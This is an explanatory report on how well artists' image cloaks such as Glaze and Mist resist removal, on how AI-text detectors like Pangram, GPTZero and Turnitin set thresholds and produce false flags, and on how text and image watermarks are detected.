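Hönig and colleagues put mimicry's success rate against Glaze at about 30% when no one tries to remove the cloak, whereas the original evaluation implied at most 10%. They calculated the 10% from that evaluation's results, in which mimicry failed on about 4% of unprotected art and succeeded on about 6% of cloaked art. A rater comparing the two imitations should prefer the one from cloaked art only if it succeeded or the other one failed, which can happen in at most 4% + 6% = 10% of cases.

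Hönig and colleagues think the gap probably comes from a change of training script, the program that fine-tunes the generator. They chose a standard script from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, without considering any cloak. When they noticed how poorly Glaze performed, they asked its developers for the original script and found small differences in software and settings. The developers' script also ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the published evaluation lists version 2.1, and it produced noticeably worse imitations than the Hugging Face script even from unprotected art.

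They show the effect with pictures by one artist, Stas Voloshin. The Glaze team's script produced poor imitations from his cloaked art, and the standard script produced much better ones. This is good evidence that the script matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two evaluations the script explains, because they also differed in their raters, their questions and most of their artists.

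An artist can't control which script a copier uses. If switching scripts can undo much of the protection, a copier can defeat the cloak without trying to, or even knowing it is there. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) similarly notes that protections built against one model often weaken when someone uses a different editing system.

### Some artists kept their protection

The averages hide large differences between artists. When nobody tried to remove the cloak, imitations made from Glaze-cloaked art won only 8% of the style votes for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. With 50 votes per artist, a ten-point gap could be chance, but a 48-point gap is far too large for that. The style votes showed no sign of protection for the second artist, although the cloak still lowered the quality of the imitations.

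The first artist was the hardest to copy even from unprotected work. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the generator's inability to learn that style, which a better generator could learn. Neither artist could have found this out from Glaze, which gives users no way to check how vulnerable they are.

The best removal method worked about equally well whether or not an artist was famous. Its success rate was 42% for the historical artists and 44% for the contemporary ones, whose styles Stable Diffusion had learned much less well. This matters because the Glaze team had dismissed an earlier removal method partly for working badly on artists who were not already famous.

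### The Glaze team's answer and version 2.1

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools about their results before publishing. In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the best method had a significant effect on version 1 of its cloak and some effect on version 2.0. But it argued that removing the cloak also damages the picture. The method replaces much of the fine detail with detail generated by an image model, so some of the artist's own work is lost along with the cloak. The team found the damage worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Smooth, flat styles such as cartoons lose less, so they are more vulnerable.

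Martin and colleagues likewise write that texture hides a perturbation, while flat areas make it easier to separate from the picture. The retest gives this argument only limited support. For Albrecht Dürer, known for his finely lined prints, the best method won 26% of the quality votes against Glaze, well below the average of 39%, but it still won 38% of the style votes. A painter of heavily textured work may therefore be better protected than an anime artist, but the retest results don't suggest that texture makes anyone safe.

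The Glaze team ran its first tests with its own version of the removal method. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team acknowledged that their code produced better pictures than its own version. A tool's makers can easily underestimate an attack without meaning to, because they have less reason to keep improving it than someone who wants to copy the art.

Glaze 2.0 came out after the raters had finished, so Hönig and colleagues checked it only on Voloshin's cartoon-like pictures. They saw no improvement. Cloaks are easy to remove from cartoons, but Glaze's developers had advertised 2.0 as better for that kind of art, so the check seems fair. Mist's second version did no better.

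The Glaze team then released version 2.1, adjusted to resist the new method. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 protects against the attacks they described. The Glaze team's evidence was a set of sample pictures, so nobody can compare it directly with the 93% from the first survey or the 42% from the retest. By September 2024, researchers had trained another removal method on the output of 2.1, and *GLEAN* (2024) describes the results as promising.

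### LightShed and the detection of cloaked images

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio, presented a more general method. Because cloaking tools have to be public, anyone can run one on ordinary pictures and compare the results with the originals. LightShed learns from such examples what a tool's perturbation looks like, then finds it in new pictures and removes it. This is the method behind the TU Darmstadt announcement.

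Foerster and colleagues' detector flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and no clean ones. They also report that a single model can recognise the perturbations of several tools, including Glaze. In 2023, Shan and colleagues found that an existing technique for spotting unusual images missed nearly half of those cloaked with Glaze. The two detection rates are for different tools, but detection seems to have become much easier.

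Martin and colleagues studied why cloaks are so easy to detect. They found that the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade have a regular structure that follows the shapes in the picture, which makes them hard for people to see but gives software a pattern to learn. They also found that applying one tool after the other, as an artist might for extra safety, made the pattern easier to detect.

A company that only detects Nightshade images can protect its model by leaving them out of the training set, which is also what the artist wanted. Someone who wants to copy a particular illustrator needs her pictures, so he has to remove the cloak. LightShed can both detect and remove cloaks, so a company could use it to train on art whose owner had tried to prevent that. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, the researchers said they wanted to warn artists and help develop better defences.

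### Ordinary image editors as removal tools

Until recently, a copier who wanted to remove a cloak needed at least some technical skill. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (February 2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues showed that general-purpose image-editing models can remove cloaks without being adapted to any particular protection. Across eight case studies and six protection schemes, the models weakened every protection, and newer, larger models generally did better than older ones.

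Editing did not always remove the protection. A scheme that protects portraits from deepfakes blocked every attempt before editing, but afterwards 78% of the faces were recognisable again. A hidden mark for tracing stolen training images almost disappeared. Two watermarks remained detectable in most images, but a trivial further edit almost eliminated one of them.

Three of the eight case studies concerned an art cloak, and all three used Mist rather than Glaze. In one, the researchers removed the cloak from 19 Van Gogh pictures, fine-tuned a generator on them and used a program to identify the style of the output. Van Gogh was among the program's top three guesses for 1% of pictures with the cloak left on, 48% after a specialised removal method and 75% after the ordinary editor. He was the first guess only 4% of the time, so it is unclear how fully the style had come back. Generators have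 also already learned Van Gogh's style very well, which makes him a poor stand-in for a living illustrator.

The other two used photos of cats and human judges, 15 people in one study and six in another. After an OpenAI model had cleaned the photos, participants judged more than 80% of the resulting pictures better depictions of a cat than pictures made from photos that were never cloaked. LightShed did badly on the same photos, and participants preferred the pictures from uncloaked photos more than 85% of the time. So LightShed's success with Nightshade does not carry over to every cloak. However, these tests measure whether a generator has learned a subject, so they don't show an illustrator whether it has learned her style.

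Pleimling and colleagues also tested whether a cloak's maker could prepare for this attack. They added the editing model to the process that computes the deepfake protection, so each new perturbation had to survive an edit. Only about 17% of the 17 images withstood the attack.

Companies improve image editors for ordinary customers, without cloaks in mind, but the improvements also make the editors better at removing cloaks. For an artist, this is like an operator installing a newer face recogniser. *CopyrightMeter* (2024) had already found an example in the cloak Mist. Its developers had reported strong protection against the image service NovelAI, but the cloak had only limited effect on a later version.

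### When a cloak makes editing easier

Instead of training a model on an artist's work, a copier can give a single picture to an already trained model and ask for an altered version, which takes less skill. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that edits of cloaked pictures often followed the instructions more closely than edits of uncloaked ones.

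Researchers used Stable Diffusion to change artworks into a different style, then used software to score how well each result matched the request. For both Glaze and Mist, the result from the cloaked picture scored at least as well as the result from the original in 54% of cases on one measure and 57% on another. For PhotoGuard, a cloak designed to prevent editing, the figures were 78% and 68% on ordinary photos.

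Tang and colleagues attribute this to how such models edit. The model adds noise to the picture and then removes it, filling the noisiest areas with new material that fits the text instructions. A cloak adds a little more noise, which may let the model follow them more closely.

A cloak that made no difference would score about 50%, so the results for Glaze and Mist are better evidence that these cloaks don't prevent editing than that they help it. The PhotoGuard results are stronger evidence that a cloak can help editing. An edited picture that follows the request more closely might also keep less of the original, which an artist may or may not mind. Glaze's makers promised protection against fine-tuning, so these results don't show that they broke their promise. But an artist who hears only that Glaze "protects art from AI" would probably expect it to cover editing too.

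Video generators present a similar problem. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five protections, including Mist and PhotoGuard, on four models that turn a still picture into a video. The protection changed the videos by more than would be expected by chance in only four of the 20 combinations. On two of the models, random noise of the same strength did at least as well as any of the protections.

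### What an update can do for art already posted

Suppose an illustrator cloaked 60 pictures with Glaze 1.1 in 2023 and posted them. When version 2.1 comes out, she cloaks the originals again and replaces every copy on her website. The update helps against anyone who first visits after that, because they find only the new versions. But anyone who saved the pictures in 2023 still has the old versions, and an internet archive may have them too.

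She posts 20 new pictures with the 2.1 cloak, and a careless copier trains on all 80. In the original survey, Glaze still did well when only a quarter of the pictures had cloaks, so the new ones might spoil his results. A careful copier would train only on the 60 older pictures, which are more than enough, since Hönig and colleagues needed just 18 per artist.

A failed cloak can do less lasting harm to an artist than to someone hiding their face, because an artist's style can change. More than 81% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey said that their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their older styles. Among those with art already online, over 40% expected to add more than a quarter of their current total within a year. Badly protected pictures can gradually matter less to an illustrator whose style is still developing, if clients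 want the new style and the newer cloak works, but they remain a risk to an established artist whose style is settled.

### What a sound evaluation needs

No study so far has tested an art cloak in every way that matters to an artist. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Ways of copying | Attempts at removal | Judges | Results for each artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, Glaze | Two open generators, one commercial service | Several, by Glaze's makers | Artists | Averages for current and historical artists |
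| Hönig and colleagues | One main training script | Four methods | Paid online raters | Yes, for ten artists |
| Pleimling and colleagues, Mist tests | Two ways of fitting a generator to a few pictures | Ordinary editors and three specialised methods | Software for Van Gogh, people for cats | One artist |
| Tang and colleagues | Editing with one model | None | Software | No |

An evaluation should use several training setups, chosen by someone other than the cloak's maker. At least one should be whatever a beginner would download that month, since the gap between Glaze's two sets of results appeared before anyone had tried to remove a cloak. The setups also have to be good at copying unprotected art, because any cloak looks strong against a setup that copies poorly.

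A cloak should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular cloak, and the people running them should want them to succeed. The Glaze team tested removal in 2023, and one of the methods it tried was close to the one that worked a year later. Paying outside researchers to break the cloak before its release would probably have exposed the problem. Every such test should now include ordinary image editors, because a copier can use them with almost no effort.

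People have to judge the results. Software can easily score thousands of pictures, but both the Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues consider automatic scores unreliable for judging style. Ideally, the judges would include artists, who notice the most, and people who commission art, whose opinion decides whether the artist loses work to a copy. They should compare each imitation with one made from the same artist's unprotected pictures, as in the 2024 retest. Some of the pictures should carry random noise instead of a cloak, as in Li and colleagues' video tests, to show whether the cloak protects better than noise does.

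Finally, the results should be available for each artist, with the cloak's version number and the date. A watercolour painter learns little from an average over ten artists, because the cloak may have barely protected one artist's style while another's was hard to copy anyway. If the makers published results and sample pictures for 50 artists, she could look for those whose work is most like hers.

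## Working out what a flag from an AI-text detector means

AI-text detectors are easier to test than art cloaks in one respect. Nobody knows what a copier will try against a cloak next year, but anyone can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on essays from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly all of the flags will be false positives. Researchers have done this on a fairly large scale, and the best detectors rarely flag unaided human writing. A teacher may still find a flagged essay hard to judge, because a low error rate can produce many wrong flags and because some essays are written partly by the student and partly by a model.

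### Two ways of scoring a text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so a detector can run an essay through a model and look up how probable each of the writer's words was. It can then combine those probabilities into a number called perplexity. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

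Suppose a language model assigns the four words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely words each time. A less predictable phrase, with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/5 and 1/100, has a perplexity of about 18. Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across a text.

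The detector usually can't use the model that wrote the essay. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, studied essays by models as recent as GPT-5 but calculated perplexity with the older GPT-2, because outsiders can't calculate it directly with most of the newer models. A bigger difficulty is that people can write predictably too, especially after an editor has revised their work. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. Detectors that relied on simple word statistics had high false-positive rates and were often more likely to flag the edited version.

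Other detectors are trained classifiers. Their builders collect human texts and AI texts, often on matching subjects, and train a neural network to tell them apart without specifying what it should look for. Pangram and Originality.ai both work this way. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's maker reduces false positives by repeatedly finding human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI text and training it on those. Sources describe GPTZero differently. Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Pangram as a classifier trained on very large collections. Both descriptions may be true, since a classifier can take perplexity as one of its inputs.

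A classifier trained to separate human text from AI text may learn differences unrelated to authorship. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two standard test collections. The classifiers did well on new texts from the collection they were trained on, but much worse on other kinds of text and on text from other models. The features that mattered most also differed markedly between the two collections. A teacher therefore can't infer much about a detector's accuracy on lab reports from its accuracy on news articles.

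Even so, the commercial detectors do better in recent tests than free ones that only measure predictability. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. Pangram caught 98% of the reviews that a model had written from scratch, GPTZero caught 96%, and the best free detector caught about 70%.

### Where the threshold goes

Whatever the design, the detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, write the score as s and the threshold as τ:

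false positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = Pr(s < τ, given that AI wrote the text)

A detector might score five student-written essays at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and five AI-written ones at 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If it flags every essay that scores above 0.5, it wrongly flags one student essay and misses one AI essay. Raising that threshold to 0.75 clears every student but misses two AI essays. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all the AI essays but wrongly flags two student essays. No threshold gets all ten right, because the two sets of scores overlap.

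Jabarian and Imas measured this trade-off on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages by four AI models. When they raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its false-positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, but the share of GPT-4.1 passages it missed rose from 0.5% to 1.6%. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.7% across the same range, presumably because it scores nearly every text close to 0 or 1. A school that raised GPTZero's threshold within that range would therefore not have protected more students from false flags.

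The best threshold also varied greatly with the kind of text. For Pangram, it was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1 on novels. The researchers chose these thresholds knowing which passages were AI-written. A teacher doesn't know that, so a detector can look much better in such a test than it would in use. Originality.ai missed at most about 4% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 when the threshold was chosen for each kind of text, but 37% when it was 0.5 for everything.

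Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, then find the threshold that keeps each detector under that cap. It can then compare how much AI text the detectors miss. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text. The strictest cap in the study was 1 in 10,000, but the study used fewer than 2,000 human passages, so meeting that cap only means that a detector made no false flags in the sample.

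### Why "100%" is not a 100% chance

Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of a document AI wrote, but a teacher who sees "100% AI" on a report will probably take it as certainty. Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?* explains that the software gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores of the document's segments to produce the estimate. A score of 40% therefore means that the software classifies about two-fifths of the prose as AI-written, and 100% means all of it. If a student's style causes the software to misclassify one sentence, it may well cause the same error in the rest, and the report will then show 100% for an essay that the student wrote alone.

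Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors not to use the score as the only basis for action against a student. Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a score from 1% to 19% because false positives are more common in that range.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) explain in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, then reports the most likely label. But even a carefully calibrated probability is only right for a mix of texts like the one its maker used to calibrate it. The calculation doesn't take into account how many students in a particular class used AI.

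### How many of the flags are right

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector that flags 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of those that students wrote themselves.

| | 20% are AI-written | 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 200 | 20 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Student-written essays | 800 | 980 |
| Student-written essays flagged | 8 | about 10 |
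| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 65% |

Only the base rate differs between the columns. If it is b, the catch rate is c and the false-positive rate is f, the share of flags that are right is:

cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

When few essays are AI-written, f matters greatly. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 essay in 10,000, more than 99% of its flags would be right even in the second column.

A teacher can do the same calculation for one student. A teacher who has watched the student develop an argument over several weeks might put the chance that AI wrote the essay at 1 in 200, or odds of 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by c/f, which is 90 here, so they become 90 to 199, a chance of about 31%. The flag is a good reason to ask the student about the essay, but it is still probably wrong.

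A base rate near 2% was realistic when these tools were new. Turnitin reported that it had flagged 3.3% of 65 million papers as mostly AI-written (Campus Technology, *Turnitin AI Detection Rates*, 2023). Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can calculate the base rate from its flag rate. The detector in the example would flag 3.3% of papers if AI had written about 2.6% of them, and roughly 30% of its flags would be wrong. Turnitin's error rates may be different.

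AI writing is now far more common, at least in some settings. Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to an American public policy master's programme, which banned AI from 2023. GPTZero labelled 29% of the 2025 essays as AI-written with high confidence, and 56% of applicants had at least one such essay. It had given the same label to at most 0.3% of essays written before ChatGPT. If that error rate still held in 2025, about 1 in 100 flagged essays was written without AI.

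### Forty honest essays

Students hand in many essays. If each check of an honest student's work has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag across forty essays is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. With a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000, it is 0.4%.

In a school with 500 honest students who each write forty essays, a 1% error rate produces about 200 false flags. About 165 students (33%) would receive at least one, but only if the errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one essay doesn't make a false flag on the same student's next essay more likely. If the detector instead tended to flag a particular way of writing, all 200 flags could fall on five students. Far fewer students would be accused, but those five would appear to have cheated on every essay.

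The admissions study offers a way to check this, because every applicant wrote at least five essays. The table gives the percentage flagged before ChatGPT could have played a part, first for single essays and then for applicants with at least one flagged essay. (The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags could be correct.)

| Year | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | Pangram, "AI" | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" |
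|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 1.4 / 6.3 |
| 2021 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 4.7 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 1.6 / 7.2 |
| 2022 | 0.3 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 6.8 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 2.8 / 11.9 |

If errors were independent, an error rate of 1.4% per essay would give 6.8% of applicants at least one flag in five essays. The actual figures for 2020 were 6.3% and 6.4%, so independence seems to be a fair approximation here, with perhaps a little clustering. Averaged over the three years, Pangram's strict label wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants and GPTZero's wrongly flagged 0.8%. Over forty essays, or eight sets of five, the risk of at least one wrong flag would be roughly 2% with Pangram and 6% with GPTZero. Both are far below 33%, though a large university would still have many wrongly flagged students.

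The table also shows that the false-positive rate depends heavily on how a university treats the "mixed" label, which both companies give to texts they judge to be part human and part AI. If the university counts "mixed" as a sign of AI use, Pangram's false-positive rate rises from at most 0.1% per essay to between 1.4% and 2.8%. In 2022, the university would have suspected 12% of applicants instead of 0.5%.

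Running one essay through several detectors is also repeated checking. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built 23 detectors, each trained on text from a different model and set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When they counted an abstract as flagged if any of the 23 detectors flagged it, the share of human-written abstracts flagged rose to 11.9%. Independent errors would have given about 21%, so the detectors shared some of their mistakes. Even so, a teacher who keeps trying new detectors until one flags the essay raises the student's risk of a false flag many times over.

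An institution can also require many flags before it acts. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to one of its tracks after Pangram flagged a large share of the passages in each. Saha and colleagues estimate that Pangram wrongly labels about 3% of short texts as AI when a person wrote them and used AI only for polishing. If errors were independent, the chance of Pangram mislabelling more than half the passages in a ten-passage paper written this way would be less than one in a million. But all ten passages have the same author, and if the author's style caused the errors, the risk could be far closer to 3%. Saha and colleagues say they can't tell from their short reviews which figure is closer to the truth.

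### False flags on unaided writing

Many warnings about detectors cite tests from 2023. Mount Royal University's *Advisory*, for example, cites one in which none of 14 detectors reached 80% accuracy, and another in which false-positive rates across 16 detectors ranged from zero to 31%. Those results are out of date for the best commercial tools, but some detectors are still that bad. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, a free detector trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the kind of text. The highest rates for three other detectors were 0.8% for Pangram, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero.

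Epoch AI collected 495 human passages by 99 established writers in 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts.

Even if a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could, as a rule of thumb, be as high as 3/n. That is 0.6% for 495 texts and 1.5% for 200, which is above the 1% in the forty-essay example. In a much larger test by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, and they put the true rate at no more than 0.11%. That is compatible with Pangram's own figure of about 1 in 10,000 but doesn't confirm it.

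Some of these human texts came from public collections, so the companies may have trained their detectors on them, which would make the detectors look better than they are. The admissions essays are stronger evidence because they were in private application files. They are also the closest of these texts to what students write.

Extra material in a file can also cause errors. When Isley and colleagues removed essay questions, page headers and stray formatting before their final check, the verdict changed on 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to not AI. A student may therefore get a worse result just because a teacher pastes in the assignment question along with the answer.

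None of these recent tests included Turnitin, although it may be the detector that students meet most often. The company says that it wrongly flags less than 1% of documents. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) adds that this figure applies to documents with a score above 20%, and that the company had studied 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT. Pudasaini and colleagues note that Turnitin's stated rate for single sentences is below 4%. "Less than 1%" is too vague to help a student much, because a rate of 0.9% gives a 30% chance of at least one false flag in forty essays, while a rate of 0.01% gives a 0.4% chance.

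### Short texts

A short text gives a detector less evidence, and Hao points out that it hardly makes sense to ask whether AI wrote a single word or phrase. Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero on passages of under 50 words. GPTZero also missed 44% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but there seem to have been only nine of those. Originality.ai rejected some of the short passages without scoring them.

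Turnitin raised its minimum text length from 150 to 300 words after finding that accuracy improved with length. It also found more false positives in the first and last few sentences of a document, which are often the introduction and conclusion, and changed how it counts those sentences. A teacher who suspects one paragraph is unlikely to learn much by pasting in only that paragraph.

### Edited and mixed texts

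A flag isn't simply right or wrong when a student drafts an essay and asks a chatbot to improve the wording. Whether the student has broken a rule depends on the school, and a detector can't reliably tell polishing from ghostwriting.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 642 published abstracts before and after a Gemini model improved their prose. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15. After the AI edit, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers warn that detectors could punish honest editing, but they asked Gemini for a rewrite that sounded more human. That goes further than correcting grammar, so a teacher could reasonably say the detectors were right to flag these abstracts.

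Saha and colleagues used much stricter instructions. They told the models to preserve the content of human-written reviews, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram labelled only 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, and GPTZero 3.4%. When the instructions were looser, the models sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% as AI. A student who asks for "polishing" may therefore get added content without realising it.

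Pangram and GPTZero use the label "mixed" very differently. Pangram labelled about 22% of the strictly polished reviews as mixed and 75% as human, while GPTZero labelled about 86% as mixed and only 10.5% as human. GPTZero would therefore catch far more of the polishing for a school that banned all AI help, but it would be nearly useless to a school that allowed polishing and treated "mixed" as suspicious. The label is also unreliable when AI does more of the writing. When a model expanded a reviewer's own key points into a full review, Pangram labelled more than 90% of the results as AI rather than mixed.

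Suppose a school that allows polishing receives 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them, students wrote and then polished 500, and students wrote the other 400 alone. At the rates that Saha and colleagues measured on reviews, Pangram would label as "AI" 98 of the AI-written essays, about 16 of the polished ones and none of the rest. About 86% of those flags would be right. If the school also counted "mixed" as a flag, about 127 polished essays would be flagged, and most flags would fall on students who had followed the rules. Pangram's near-perfect record on unaided writing would not prevent these wrong flags, because they all fall on polished essays.

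Better labels may eventually reduce the problem. *MixDetect* (2026) is designed to locate AI editing word by word, whereas earlier tools give one label or score for the whole text. Hao says no generally applicable method can yet reliably identify text that mixes human and AI writing.

### What a "human" result means

Detectors catch almost all the text that students get from a short chatbot request and submit unchanged. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of 297 such passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the researchers had the same models imitate a particular author's style, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18%, and on scientific writing between 24% and 29%. Software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection also lowers catch rates, in some tests to almost nothing, so text that a detector labels "human" may still be AI-written.

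The miss rate also depends on which model the student used. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce human-written abstracts to their key points and write them up again. Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 80% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. The age of the model didn't explain the differences. The researchers also trained their own detectors only on each company's earlier models and tested them on its newer ones. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of those two models differed unusually strongly from that of their predecessors, which a teacher would have no way of noticing.

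Suppose again that AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and that the detector never flags an honest one. If it misses 6.5% of the AI essays, 13 of the 813 essays it passes are AI-written, or under 2%. If it misses 80%, 160 of the 960 it passes are AI-written, or 17%. The teacher started with a 20% chance that any given essay was AI-written, so in the second case a "human" result barely lowers that chance. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished with it. Its replacement may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but the teacher would need a new test to know.

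## Reading the result of a watermark or provenance check

A watermark detector looks for a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose, so a new model's unfamiliar style can't mislead it the way it can mislead an AI-text detector. Finding the signal is strong evidence that the maker's AI had some part in the file. A negative result is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't involved, mainly because many AI-made files never carried a signal that the particular detector can read.

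### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues showed how to hide a signal in those picks. Before each pick, software feeds the previous token into a formula that the maker can keep secret. The formula splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and the software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Where only one word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost is too small to change the choice. The lists change with the previous token, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout.

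Anyone who has the formula can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. A person who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the detector tests whether there are too many:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Chance alone would give about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number. So z is how many standard deviations g is above γT.

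Suppose γ is 0.5 and 130 tokens in a 200-token text are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which they calculate would happen to about 3 in 100,000 human texts. A 40-token answer with the same share of green tokens, 26 out of 40, has a z of only 1.9. About 4 in 100 human passages of that length would have at least 26 green tokens by chance, so the detector can't reasonably flag it. For z to exceed 4, the 40-token answer would need 33 green tokens (83%), while a 1,000-token essay would need only 564 (56%).

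In the researchers' own test on 200-token texts, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting something it had memorised. The detector can also mistake human writing for watermarked text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

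### The text watermarks now in use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both began watermarking text in 2026. Unlike the green list, their methods don't favour any words on average. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that uses a secret key and the last few words, instead of a random number generator, to choose each word. OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the original ones, and uses a secret key to select one set. With either method, a detector that has the key can check whether the word choices fit it more often than they would by chance.

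OpenAI's published detection rates are well below 98.4%. The company tested textGrain on 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 69.0% of the marked texts in Spanish, the best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI can raise the lower rates by strengthening the mark in those languages. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 test, which used a different model and a far stricter threshold, but they are more relevant to the text people see now. If ChatGPT wrote half of a batch of Romanian texts, and each text it wrote carried the standard watermark, a negative result would lower the chance that ChatGPT wrote a particular text from 50% to 37%.

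For now, a teacher can't run this check. OpenAI gives its text detector only to research, academic and similar institutions that it has approved, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would soon offer a detection service. Anthropic is marking text from its new models worldwide, but ChatGPT adds the mark only in the EU, and developers who use OpenAI's models outside the EU have to turn it on. An essay that a student in the US took from ChatGPT would therefore have no watermark.

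Even a correct positive result doesn't establish who wrote a text. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI. Anthropic's explanation suggests the risk is much greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word of a translation. After light proofreading, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and Claude's corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected.

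### How an image watermark works

Images have far more room for a hidden signal. A simplified watermark for a picture with a million pixels starts with a secret pattern that randomly labels half the pixels plus and half minus. The encoder, the program that adds the mark, makes each plus pixel one step brighter on a 256-level scale and each minus pixel one step darker, a change nobody can see. The decoder, which looks for the mark, adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts the total for the minus pixels.

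In an unmarked picture, the two sums are nearly equal. If brightness typically varies by about 50 steps around the picture's average, chance would make the sums differ by about 50,000. The mark adds a million to that difference, or 20 standard deviations, compared with 4.2 for the 200-token text. A mark spread this widely can survive some damage, such as mild compression, because the decoder still has plenty of pixels to add up.

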